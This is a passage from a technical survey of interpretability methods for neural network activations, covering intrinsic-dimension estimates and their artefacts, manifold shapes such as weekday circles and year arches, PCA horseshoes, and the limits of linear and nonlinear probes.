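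The theorem applies more directly to the image classifiers than to the language models. In an image classifier, researchers record a whole layer, which is a function of the layer before it. In a language model, they usually record only the last token's vector, which also receives information from earlier tokens at every attention step. If 10,000 texts of equal length all end in "the", their last-token vectors are identical before the first layer and different after it. The true dimension of the last-token vectors can therefore rise. The theorem limits only the dimension of all the tokens' vectors taken together, so the rise that Schulte and Rügamer measured in language models does not contradict it.

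Schulte and Rügamer's second argument does cover language models. A finite vocabulary allows only a countable number of finite texts, so each layer can produce only a countable number of vectors. Each vector that occurs has a positive probability, and a ball around it has at least that probability, however small the ball. The pointwise dimension is therefore zero in every layer, and any positive estimate is wrong. Schulte and Rügamer do not extend this argument to images, because they regard pixels as approximations of continuous light.

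### Reading the estimate at a finite scale

Both arguments concern the limit as r approaches zero, which no sample of 10,000 points can reach. Researchers can avoid the contradiction by treating the estimate as a description of how the data are arranged over a stated range of distances. Such an estimate can rise even when the true dimension does not.

If 1,000 points are scattered over a flat strip 1,000 units long and 0.1 units wide, neighbours are typically about one unit apart, ten times the width, so TwoNN gives an estimate close to 1. A linear layer that shrinks the length by a factor of 10,000 turns the strip into a square, and the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension is 2 in both cases. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) uses this kind of stretching to show that an estimate can be misleadingly low, and attributes apparent rises near the input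 to using a finite set of points. In the study's convolutional networks, which were trained on artificial hierarchical data, the estimate only fell with depth.

The finite-scale reading is close to existing practice. Cheng and colleagues wrote that the estimate depends on scale in almost every real system, and they looked for a range of scales where it was stable before choosing one. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that the location of the central peak hardly depends on the neighbourhood size. But for the speech model WavLM, the same study used a smaller scale in the last two-thirds of the layers than in the first third, so that profile combines measurements at two scales. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) found that the estimate's correlations with other properties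 of a network were strongest for small neighbourhoods, whichever of several estimators it used.

A higher dimension estimate in layer 15 than in layer 5 shows that the points are arranged differently, but not that the network has created more independent quantities.

### What drives the pattern

The profile is similar across many independently trained networks, so it probably reflects something real. Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in the distances the estimators use. In the early layers of language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratios towards 1 and raised the estimates. For example, if every point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, TwoNN gives about 10.5. Adding 10 to both distances raises the estimate to about 20.5, but doubling them leaves it at 10.5.

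The number of coordinates can't explain the rise in estimated dimension, because it was 4,096 in every layer. The average angle between vectors also stayed roughly constant. The vectors did get longer, closely matching the growth in neighbour distances, but lengthening every vector by the same factor leaves the ratios between distances unchanged, so length alone can't explain the rise. In the image classifiers, vectors tended to get shorter with depth.

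The entropy of the eigenvalue shares, which is the logarithm of the effective rank, matched the dimension estimates most closely. The two followed similar patterns in language models, vision transformers and image classifiers. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest that the profile mainly reflects variance spreading over more linear directions and then concentrating again.

The entropy of the covariance eigenvalues may rise and fall with the dimension estimate across layers, but it can't fully explain the estimate, which also depends on structure that the eigenvalues miss. Ansuini and colleagues generated Gaussian points with the same covariance as the last hidden layer of a VGG network, and therefore the same eigenvalues and entropy. TwoNN estimated a dimension of about 18 for the real activations and about a hundred times that for the Gaussian points. In language models, shuffling the text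 lowered the intrinsic dimension of the activations but raised the number of directions needed for 99 per cent of the variance.

### Local and global regimes

The choice of texts can affect a dimension estimate as much as anything inside the network. When Osman and colleagues compared nouns and prepositions, nouns appeared to have the higher dimension until both groups contained 25 different words, and then the order reversed.

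Suppose that N texts end in n different words, with m = N/n texts per word. Each text then has m − 1 others that share its last word. GRIDE compares the distances to neighbours k/2 and k. If k is smaller than m, both neighbours can share the text's last word, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime. Once k reaches m, the farther neighbour must have a different last word. Once k/2 reaches m, both must, and the estimate is in the global regime. Setting m equal to k gives the start of the transition:

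n = N/k.

For 10,000 texts and k = 128, the transition starts at about 78 different words and is complete at about 156. The original comparison had more than 2,600 nouns, with fewer than four texts per noun, so the noun estimate was well inside the global regime and measured how the nouns are arranged relative to one another. It had only about 43 prepositions, with roughly 230 texts each, so the preposition estimate was in the local regime and measured how each preposition varies with its context. With 25 words per group and 400 texts per word, both estimates were in the local regime. The reversed result suggests that a preposition's vector varies with context in more ways than a noun's does, but it does not show that prepositions differ more from one another.

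To test the formula, Osman and colleagues built eleven datasets of 10,000 texts, with between 1 and 10,000 different nouns, and used six values of k from 16 to 512. If the counting argument is right, the switch should depend only on k/m. In Qwen3-8B, the curves for all six values of k nearly coincided and rose through the predicted point, k/m = 1. They repeated the test on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek LLM 7B and four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and the switch came at the predicted point in all eight models. The Levina–Bickel method and a dataset with several parts of speech gave the same pattern.

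The argument assumes that vectors with the same last word cluster together. Osman and colleagues checked this by measuring the fraction of a text's nearest m − 1 neighbours that shared its last word. This fraction was close to 1 in early and middle layers, but fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the final layers for the datasets with the most varied words.

The central peak appeared in both regimes, so vocabulary doesn't explain it. For datasets at the transition, however, a second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers. Osman and colleagues regard this peak as an artefact of moving from the local to the global regime. Cheng and colleagues had also seen a late peak in all five of their models. It was lower than the main peak in four models and equally high in the fifth. The same check could show whether their late peak has the same cause.

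### Changing the coordinates

Some dimension counts also depend on the axes used to record the activations. In many transformers, one can rotate the activation space and adjust the neighbouring weights so that every output stays the same. Karasan (2026) argues in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that a statistic can describe a model's function only if no such reparameterization changes it.

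Parallel analysis, a common way to choose how many principal components to keep, fails this test. It shuffles each column of the activation table separately, which preserves each coordinate's values but breaks the correlations between coordinates. It then keeps the leading components whose eigenvalues exceed nearly all of those from the shuffled tables.

Suppose all the variance lies along the first of two axes and equals 1. Shuffling leaves the largest eigenvalue at 1, so no eigenvalue of the real data exceeds its shuffled counterpart and the count is 0. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate has a variance of 0.5. The largest eigenvalue of the real data is still 1, but shuffling reduces it to about 0.5, so the count becomes 1.

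Karasan tested this on four small language models, using passages from three question-answering datasets. In the simplest version, which only subtracted column means, rotation left the eigenvalues of the real data unchanged apart from rounding error, but the component count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages.

In the full procedure, which also divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and included a fifth model, rotation changed the number of components by a median of 2, from a typical count of 39. The procedure then used these components to decide whether a passage contained the evidence for an answer, and in the median comparison rotation changed 26 per cent of these decisions. Without a rotation, new random shuffles changed 74 of 1,200 counts and none of the decisions.

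TwoNN, GRIDE and the Levina–Bickel method use only distances, which rotation preserves. The participation ratio and effective rank use only eigenvalues, which it also preserves. Scaling the coordinates separately is a different matter, as the strip example shows:

| Measure | Rotation | Same scaling for every coordinate | Separate scaling of each coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pointwise dimension | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
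| TwoNN, GRIDE, Levina–Bickel | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| Participation ratio, effective rank, directions for 99% of variance | Unchanged | Unchanged | Can change |
| Participation ratio corrected for a limited number of neurons | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
| Parallel analysis after subtracting means | Can change | Unchanged | Can change |
| Any of these estimators after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation | Can change | Unchanged | Unchanged |

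The neuron correction depends on the choice of axes because it leaves out each neuron's product with itself. Along the principal axes, different coordinates have zero covariance, so the denominator of the corrected ratio would be close to zero. This is another reason to correct only for the number of inputs when the whole layer is available.

Scaling each coordinate separately can also leave a network's outputs unchanged. A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through, so doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights has no effect on later layers. This rescaling changes the distances between activation vectors, so even TwoNN fails Karasan's criterion in such a network. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes the estimate independent of the scaling but dependent on how the activations are rotated.

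### Controls

- Repeat the measurement on an untrained copy of the network and on shuffled text.
- Run the same estimator on Gaussian points with the same covariance. If the result matches the real one, the estimate may reflect only the eigenvalues.
- Use the same values of k in every layer, and check whether the peak stays in place as k changes.
- Match datasets for input length and for the number of different last words. Baroni and colleagues got their highest estimates from their longest inputs.
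- Compare the number of different last words with N/k, and measure the same-word fraction in each layer before interpreting a late peak.
- Rotate the stored vectors at random and recalculate, which should change nothing. Then multiply each coordinate by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 to see how far the result depends on scaling.
- Report "an estimated dimension of 15 at k = 64", for example, rather than "a 15-dimensional manifold".

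## Describing the shape and ruling out artefacts

A straight line, a spiral and a circle all have an intrinsic dimension of one. To tell such shapes apart, researchers measure distances along them and how sharply they bend, and check whether they enclose holes. They also have to rule out artefacts of PCA, which produces arches and waves from almost any data that vary smoothly.

### Distance along the shape

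The straight line between two activation vectors can cut across a region where the network never puts any. The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that stays on the manifold. On a weekday circle of radius 1, the two distances drift apart as the days do:

| Days apart | Straight line | Along the circle | Through neighbouring days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
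| 3 | 1.95 | 2.69 | 2.60 |

A computer can calculate the last column without using the fact that the points lie on a circle. It links each point to its K nearest neighbours, gives each link its straight-line length, and finds the shortest route between points along the links. With K = 2, the routes are about 3 per cent too short because the links are straight and the circle is curved. But the route between days three apart is still exactly three times as long as the route between adjacent days.

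The choice of K matters. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, used the smallest K that kept the graph connected, which was 10 for the years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2. Ranking the years by their graph distance from 1900 reproduced the true order with a rank correlation above 0.99. But one false link can badly distort the distances. If points cover 300 degrees of a circle of radius 1, the route between the two ends is 5.2 units long, and a link across the gap cuts it to 1. Modell and colleagues report that they often had to prune links by hand, and a researcher doing this could adjust the graph to fit the expected answer.

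Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, measured geodesic distance without a graph. They reduced activation vectors from Llama 3.1 8B to 64 principal components, averaged the vectors for each weekday, month, letter or age, and ran a smooth curve through the averages. They took the length along the curve as the geodesic distance and compared it with distances between the model's outputs. This avoids short circuits, but it can't test whether the values lie in order, because drawing the curve requires already having an order.

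Multidimensional scaling turns a table of distances into a map. It squares every distance, subtracts the mean of each row and column, adds back the overall mean, and multiplies by −½. If the distances come from points in flat space, the result is the table of dot products between the centred points. The eigenvectors of this table, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the coordinates of the map.

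Straight-line distances reproduce the PCA plot. Isomap instead uses geodesic distances from a neighbour graph, which lets it unroll a spiral into a straight line, but it can't unroll a loop. For the weekdays, with neighbouring days one unit apart, the eigenvalues are 8.4, 8.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0, −1.8 and −1.8. The two large ones put the days on a circle, and the negative ones mean that no arrangement in flat space has exactly these distances.

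### Curvature

Curvature is the rate at which a path changes direction. For three consecutive points, it is roughly the angle between the first step and the second, in radians, divided by the average length of the two steps. On the weekday circle, each turn is 51 degrees, or 0.90 radians, and each step is 0.87 long, so the estimate is 1.03, compared with the exact value of 1 for a circle of radius 1.

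Noise easily distorts this estimate. When the noise is larger than the spacing between points, each step is mostly noise, and in a high-dimensional space the typical turn approaches 120 degrees even if the underlying path is straight. Averaging over many texts for each value helps, as does measuring the turns between points that lie further apart. A high-dimensional random walk, in which every step takes a new random direction, turns by about 90 degrees per step however close the points are, whereas a smooth curve turns less per step as the points get closer together.

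### Persistent homology on a noisy circle

Persistent homology counts pieces, loops and cavities across a range of scales. For example, given 60 evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the method links every pair of points no more than a chosen distance ε apart and fills in a triangle wherever three points are all linked to one another. A loop counts only if filled triangles don't cover it.

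At small ε, the points form 60 separate pieces. At ε = 0.105, each point links to its neighbours and the pieces merge into a ring, which forms one loop. Larger values add links and triangles that thicken the ring, but the hole remains until ε = 1.73, the side of the largest equilateral triangle that fits in the circle. Triangles then cover the centre and the loop disappears. Software draws each loop as a bar from the ε where it appears to the ε where it disappears, and a long bar is the evidence for a circle.

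In real samples, that bar starts later and ends earlier. If the 60 points fall at random around the circle, the largest gap is usually about 0.5 wide, and the main loop can't appear until a link spans it. Points slightly off the circle also form small loops, which soon fill in and show up as short bars. A single point at the centre ends the main loop at ε = 1, because it forms a triangle with every neighbouring pair on the ring.

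Noise in many dimensions does more damage. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. This would barely show in a plot of two coordinates, but it adds about 3.3 to every squared distance, so the loop now appears at about 1.81 and vanishes at about 2.51. The ratio of the second value to the first falls from more than 16 without the noise to 1.4 with it. Researchers therefore usually reduce the dimension first, often with PCA, and the result then also depends on how PCA changes the data.

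Persistent homology doesn't use the labels, so a circle gives the same bars whether the weekdays are in order or scrambled. It can also detect a false loop in an arch whose ends nearly meet. For example, points covering 300 degrees of the circle produce a loop from ε = 1 to 1.73.

### Why weekdays form a circle

We can predict the weekday circle just by assuming that the similarity of two days, measured as the dot product of their vectors, depends only on how many days apart they are. The similarity is then s₀ for a day and itself, and s₁, s₂ or s₃ for days one, two or three apart. Each row of the 7 × 7 similarity matrix is the row above shifted by one place, so the matrix is circulant.

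Multiply this matrix by a vector whose entry for day j is cos(2πkj/7). The new entry for day j is

Σ sₘ cos(2πk(j + m)/7), summed over m = −3, …, 3,

where sₘ and s₋ₘ are equal. Each term expands into a product of cosines minus a product of sines. The sine products for m and −m cancel, which leaves the original entry multiplied by

λₖ = s₀ + 2s₁ cos(2πk/7) + 2s₂ cos(4πk/7) + 2s₃ cos(6πk/7).

The cosine vector is therefore an eigenvector, and the same steps show that the matching sine vector has the same eigenvalue. Each of k = 1, 2 and 3 gives one such pair, and k = 0 gives a constant vector, which PCA removes by subtracting the mean.

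With similarities of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three pairs of components have eigenvalues of 1.43, 0.32 and 0.25. In the kth pair, PCA puts day j at the angle 2πkj/7 on a circle of radius √(2λₖ/7), so the radii are 0.64, 0.30 and 0.27. The first two components hold 72 per cent of the variance and place the days in weekly order. In the third and fourth, the week goes round the circle twice, so the days appear in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

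The circulant pattern alone doesn't guarantee an ordered circle. If every pair of different days were equally similar, all three eigenvalues would be equal and no plane would stand out. Similarity has to fall off gradually with distance for the slowest wave to dominate.

### Arches and ripples in open-ended sequences

Years and ages do not wrap around, so the first and last values have neighbours on only one side and the matrix is no longer circulant. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, solved this case for positions from −1 to 1 whose similarity falls off as exp(−distance/σ). The components are still sines and cosines, but they no longer fit a whole number of cycles into the range. A wave of frequency k has variance proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²), so slow waves have the most variance.

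For σ = 2, the first three frequencies are 1.84, 3.19 and 4.82. The first component rises almost all the way from one end to the other, and the second rises and falls once, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. The third adds another bend, which looks like a ripple in three dimensions. The second and third components have 35 and 15 per cent of the first's variance, respectively.

### Text statistics as a source of shape

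Karkada and colleagues traced these similarities to how often words appear near each other. They used word embeddings trained on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. If Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which words i and j occur close together and Pᵢ is the frequency of word i, training approximately makes the dot products match

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

which is positive when two words appear together more often than chance. For months, this quantity depended mainly on the number of months between them, and for years on the gap in time. Both fell off roughly exponentially. The predicted loop for months and rippled curve for years resembled the embeddings, and also the activation vectors of the language model Gemma 2 2B.

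The fit had some exceptions. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, so the researchers left it out when calculating the principal components. The curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, which a disproportionate number of Wikipedia articles cover. The theory also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, which is false for Wikipedia. Karkada and colleagues think this is why they failed to predict the overall size of the waves, though they predicted the frequencies and relative sizes correctly.

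Even when the researchers reset every month–month co-occurrence entry to the value expected by chance, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months on a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal, such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the altered month data restored the order, while adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

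Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that compression matters too. They trained small autoencoders on lists showing which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. The autoencoders had to compress each list into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. With 1,000 numbers, the months formed a circle, because overlap between related words can help reconstruction. For example, "December" in a passage is evidence for "Christmas". In a toy version with 12 features in a cycle, the circle appeared when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, the features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, each had its own direction, perpendicular to the others. The data had the same cyclic correlations throughout, so those correlations alone are not enough to produce a circle.

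A circle or map can also come from the task. Prieto and colleagues trained one network on modular addition (clock-style arithmetic) and another to predict the compass direction of one American city from another. Each pair of inputs occurred only once, so the networks had no correlations to copy. The first network still learned a circle, and the second still learned a map.

### When similarity measures distance

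Word statistics can explain why neighbouring values of a concept have similar vectors. Modell and colleagues worked out when these similarities also preserve distances. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the cosine similarity of two nearby values is g(d²), where d is their distance in the concept and g is a smooth function with g′(0) < 0. The squared straight-line distance between the vectors is 2 − 2g(d²), which is about −2g′(0)d² for small d. Each small step along the manifold is therefore about √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the step in the concept. Adding up these steps shows that geodesic distance is proportional to distance in the concept.

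For example, if two years that are d years apart have similarity exp(−d²/200), each year adds about 0.1 to the path. Fifty years then add about 5, while the straight-line distance levels off near 1.41.

In GPT-2, geodesic distances between years did not match calendar distances, because recent years were too far apart. Replacing each year with log(2019 − year) raised the correlation to 0.99 (GPT-2 was released in 2019). On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose the logarithm after the calendar scale had failed, and they used only one model, so the logarithmic scale needs to be tested on another. Topological methods could not have distinguished the two scales, because both keep the years in the same order. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, ordinary circular distance gave a correlation of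 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker.

This theorem is hard to reconcile with the exponential fall-off that Karkada and colleagues measured. If similarity is exp(−d/σ), the squared straight-line distance between nearby values is proportional to d rather than d². Each halving of the spacing between points then makes the measured path about 1.4 times as long, so its length grows without limit, and consecutive steps turn by roughly 90 degrees, as in a random walk. Keeping only the first few waves removes the problem, because a sum of a few waves is smooth. That may be why Modell and colleagues usually had to project their text embeddings onto a few components before distances fitted, even though the discarded components often had clear structure.

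### Arches without a special cause

Statisticians found these curves long before language models existed. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) mapped 401 members of the US House of Representatives by how often they disagreed in 669 votes. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. To explain them, they assumed that politicians sit at even intervals along a straight line and that only the distances between near neighbours are reliable. They modelled the second assumption by replacing each distance d with 1 − exp(−d), which levels off for distant pairs. Multidimensional scaling of these new distances turned the straight line into a horseshoe.

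This calculation also predicts the curve for years. With σ = 2 and a change of units, the frequencies of Karkada and colleagues are the same as those Diaconis and colleagues found in 2008. The 2008 paper also gives a more general reason for the horseshoe, drawing on follow-up work by the statistician Jan de Leeuw. For similarity tables of this kind, the first eigenvector rises steadily and the second has a single peak, so plotting them against each other always gives a horseshoe.

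Random walks also produce these curves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) proves that principal component k of a random walk with n steps follows cos(πkt/n) at step t. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched this formula closely. The first two components of such a walk hold about 76 per cent of its variance, and plotting one against the other gives a clean arch.

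Neuroscientists call the problem phantom oscillations, after a 2023 paper by M. Shinn. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) summarises its finding that PCA extracts waves from signals that are merely smooth in time or space, or that are copies of one signal with different delays. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of delays. If neuron i responds as z(t + τᵢ) and the delay τᵢ is small, its response is about z(t) + τᵢz′(t). The population therefore has a second component, the derivative of z, although it carries only one signal. When z is a bell-shaped pulse, plotting one component against the other gives a closed loop.

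PCA only rotates and projects, so it can't bend a straight line. If activation vectors form an arch in a PCA plot, they do not lie on a line in the original space. But any ordered set of points will form an arch if similarity falls with distance in the order and then levels off. An arch is therefore weak evidence for any more specific structure, and the table of pairwise similarities is often more informative.

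### Checks

Shuffling the labels tests whether the order is real. For the weekdays, one can add up the distances from Monday to Tuesday, Tuesday to Wednesday and so on, back to Monday, then repeat the sum for every other order. Seven points allow 360 round trips, so the calendar order would be the shortest by luck about 0.3 per cent of the time. Twelve months allow almost 20 million. It is best to shuffle the names of the seven averages rather than the labels of individual texts. Shuffling the text labels pulls all the averages together, and seven distinct clusters in no particular order would then pass the test.

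An arch from a random walk would also pass this test, because its points are in order. To address this, researchers should run the whole analysis on both the real data and random smooth data, and look for features that only the real data has. The random data should have the same number of points and dimensions and the same rate of fall-off, and should form a closed loop for weekdays and an open curve for years. A simpler check compares the real components with the known traits of phantom oscillations, which typically give each component its own frequency, with more variance in the slower ones. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) makes this comparison for a network trained on properties of atomic nuclei. The network's vectors for proton numbers separated even numbers from odd ones, which smoothness would not produce. The kinks at the world wars are similar evidence, because they tie the curve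 for years to events in those years.

Held-out data show whether a shape extends beyond the points that defined it. In the city network of Prieto and colleagues, a linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.98. A high score is weaker evidence when the values form an ordered sequence, such as years. The first component of a long random walk explains 98.6 per cent of the variance in the step number, so years could be easy to predict from a path with no further structure. Holding out texts as well as values is a stricter test. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fitted a curve for release dates to half of 29,503 songs, films and books and scored each component separately on the other half.

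Looking beyond two components can change the description of a shape. Engels and colleagues plotted circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. Modell and colleagues rotated the plot and found that the circles also weave up and down along a third component. Leading components can also reflect something other than the concept. For the names of US states in Gemma 2 2B, the first component separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and Karkada and colleagues left it out of their maps. A report should give the variance of every component examined and name any that the researchers dropped.

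A shape that passes these checks shows how a network arranges the values of a concept, but not whether the network uses that arrangement. Word embeddings, for example, place the months in a circle but do no calendar arithmetic. Testing whether a network uses a shape requires an intervention. Prieto and colleagues replaced over 90 per cent of the city network's embedding dimensions with their averages, keeping only the subspace that held the map, and accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. When they removed the map and kept the rest, accuracy fell to 22 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues moved activation vectors between the averages for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly as the vectors moved, which they took as evidence that its curves are more than geometric artefacts.

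## Reading out a known concept with probes and fitted curves

Researchers who have inputs labelled with a concept's values can look for that concept directly in the activation vectors. A probe tests whether they can recover the concept, and a fitted curve describes how the network arranges its values. Both methods can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the network.

### Linear and nonlinear probes

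The usual nonlinear alternative to a linear probe is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that computes W₂·ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. Researchers train both probes on the same activation vectors and compare their accuracy on held-out inputs. If the MLP does much better, the probed network may encode the concept nonlinearly, but the difference in accuracy alone doesn't prove it.

But the MLP may have computed the concept itself. An MLP needs only two hidden units to output the exclusive-or of two stored bits a and b, as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a). More generally, if an activation vector preserves all the information in the input, a large enough MLP can learn any function of that input. A gap between the two probes could therefore mean that the feature is non-linearly encoded, that the MLP combined several linear features, or that it memorised its training examples.

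### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe memorises. They probed the language model ELMo for the part of speech of each word, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Random tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

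| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Penalising large weights and training on fewer examples also helped in some settings. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help reliably, although it was the most popular way to restrain probes.

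*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the representation can help with the random task too. Each word's random tag depends only on the word's identity, which activation vectors usually contain. Selectivity therefore partly measures how easily a probe can identify words. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this objection. They found that ELMo's first layer gave slightly better tagging than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), and suggested that word identity may be easier to read in the first layer.

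For a continuous concept, researchers can shuffle the labels instead. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles them ten times and reports 1 − (error with real labels)/(average error with shuffled labels). A score of 0 means the real labels were no easier to predict than the shuffled ones.

A good control targets a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activation vectors from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control.

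### The Othello board

The best-known gap between linear and nonlinear probes came from a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello, a game where players capture each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that a nonlinear probe on the network's activations classified squares as black, white or empty with 98.7 per cent accuracy in its best layer, while a linear probe reached 75.0 per cent. A probe could get about the same score as the linear one by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc, since roughly half the squares are empty on average over a game.

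In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe then reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, more than the nonlinear probe had achieved with the old labels. A disc's colour is in effect an exclusive-or of two linear features, so the nonlinear probe had probably been computing that exclusive-or.

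The network also appears to use the relative labels. Some of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, attended only to one player's moves and switched player every turn. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, the predicted moves had an average of 0.10 errors relative to the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with the original study's nonlinear editing method. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game and found that the models learned very similar board features.

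The gap came from the researchers' choice of labels. Anyone who finds a similar gap should first try other ways of describing the concept, although they can't be sure they have tried them all.

### Places and dates

In other cases, nonlinear probes hardly outperformed linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed three sizes of Llama 2 for the locations of places and for the dates of people, works and headlines. In the largest model, the linear probe had an R² of 0.911 for places around the world and 0.885 for the release dates of songs, films and books. An MLP with 256 hidden units scored 0.926 and 0.884. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the MLP never beat the linear probe by more than 0.02, and it did worse in nine. Since an MLP can closely approximate a linear probe, the lower scores probably reflect overfitting.

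Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. The weaker conclusion is safer because a linear probe can also decode a curved representation. For example, a linear probe can read a point's position along a helix perfectly from its coordinate on the helix's axis, even though the helix also bends through two other dimensions.

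They also considered whether the model stores only which country a place is in. A linear probe could then create the map itself by assigning each country's average latitude to that country's direction. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for places in the omitted country. The probe put omitted countries in roughly the right direction but not the right location. This is better than country labels alone would predict, but a hierarchy of regions that cross borders could still explain it. Leaving out whole decades of release dates raised the error only from 0.105 to 0.122.

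A linear probe can also succeed simply because the activation vector has many coordinates. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, converted pairs of numbers into 256 random waves and passed these through an untrained network. Once the network had about 100 outputs, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. They therefore recommend also predicting the activation vector from the concept. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls this an encoding probe and the usual kind a decoding probe. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, the two numbers linearly explained about 20 per cent of the variance in the untrained network's activations, compared with 99 per cent in a network trained to report the numbers with a penalty on large weights.

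Real networks fell in between. In the vision model DINOv3, a linear probe recovered the positions of objects in cartoon scenes with an R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18 per cent of the variance in the activations. In an untrained copy, they explained 2 per cent. A concept can be important and still explain a low share of the variance, because a general-purpose network represents many other things. Curvature also lowers the share, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. On the ideal weekday circle, the day's number linearly explains only 33 per cent of the variance in the coordinates, although the day alone determines them. The cosine and sine of the day's angle linearly explain 100 per cent.

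### A code that a standard nonlinear probe misses

The small recurrent networks in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* encode a feature non-linearly. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, compressed them into one activation vector, and then had to repeat them in order. While repeating them, it received each output as its next input.

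The smallest networks stored a token's position in the size of its contribution. In a simplified version with a scale factor of 0.4, the network stores the sequence c, a, b as

h = e_c + 0.4e_a + 0.16e_b,

where e_c, e_a and e_b are the tokens' directions. The first token dominates, because all the later ones together have a weight below 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + … = 0.67. The network outputs c, subtracts e_c, and is left with a vector in which a dominates. This onion code saves space, since 30 tokens in nine positions would otherwise need 270 distinguishable directions, in a vector with as few as 48 coordinates.

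Csordás and colleagues first tested two linear explanations, one in which each position has its own subspace and one in which each pair of neighbouring tokens does. They learned the best subspaces, swapped their contents between two sequences, and checked whether the network then repeated the intended mixture. To test the onion explanation, they subtracted the old token's learned direction and added the new one's, both scaled for the position.

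| Accuracy, by length of activation vector | 64 | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on the task | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 31% | 89% | 99% |
| MLP probe | 4% | 55% | 98% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping one subspace per position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| Swapping one subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| Onion intervention | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

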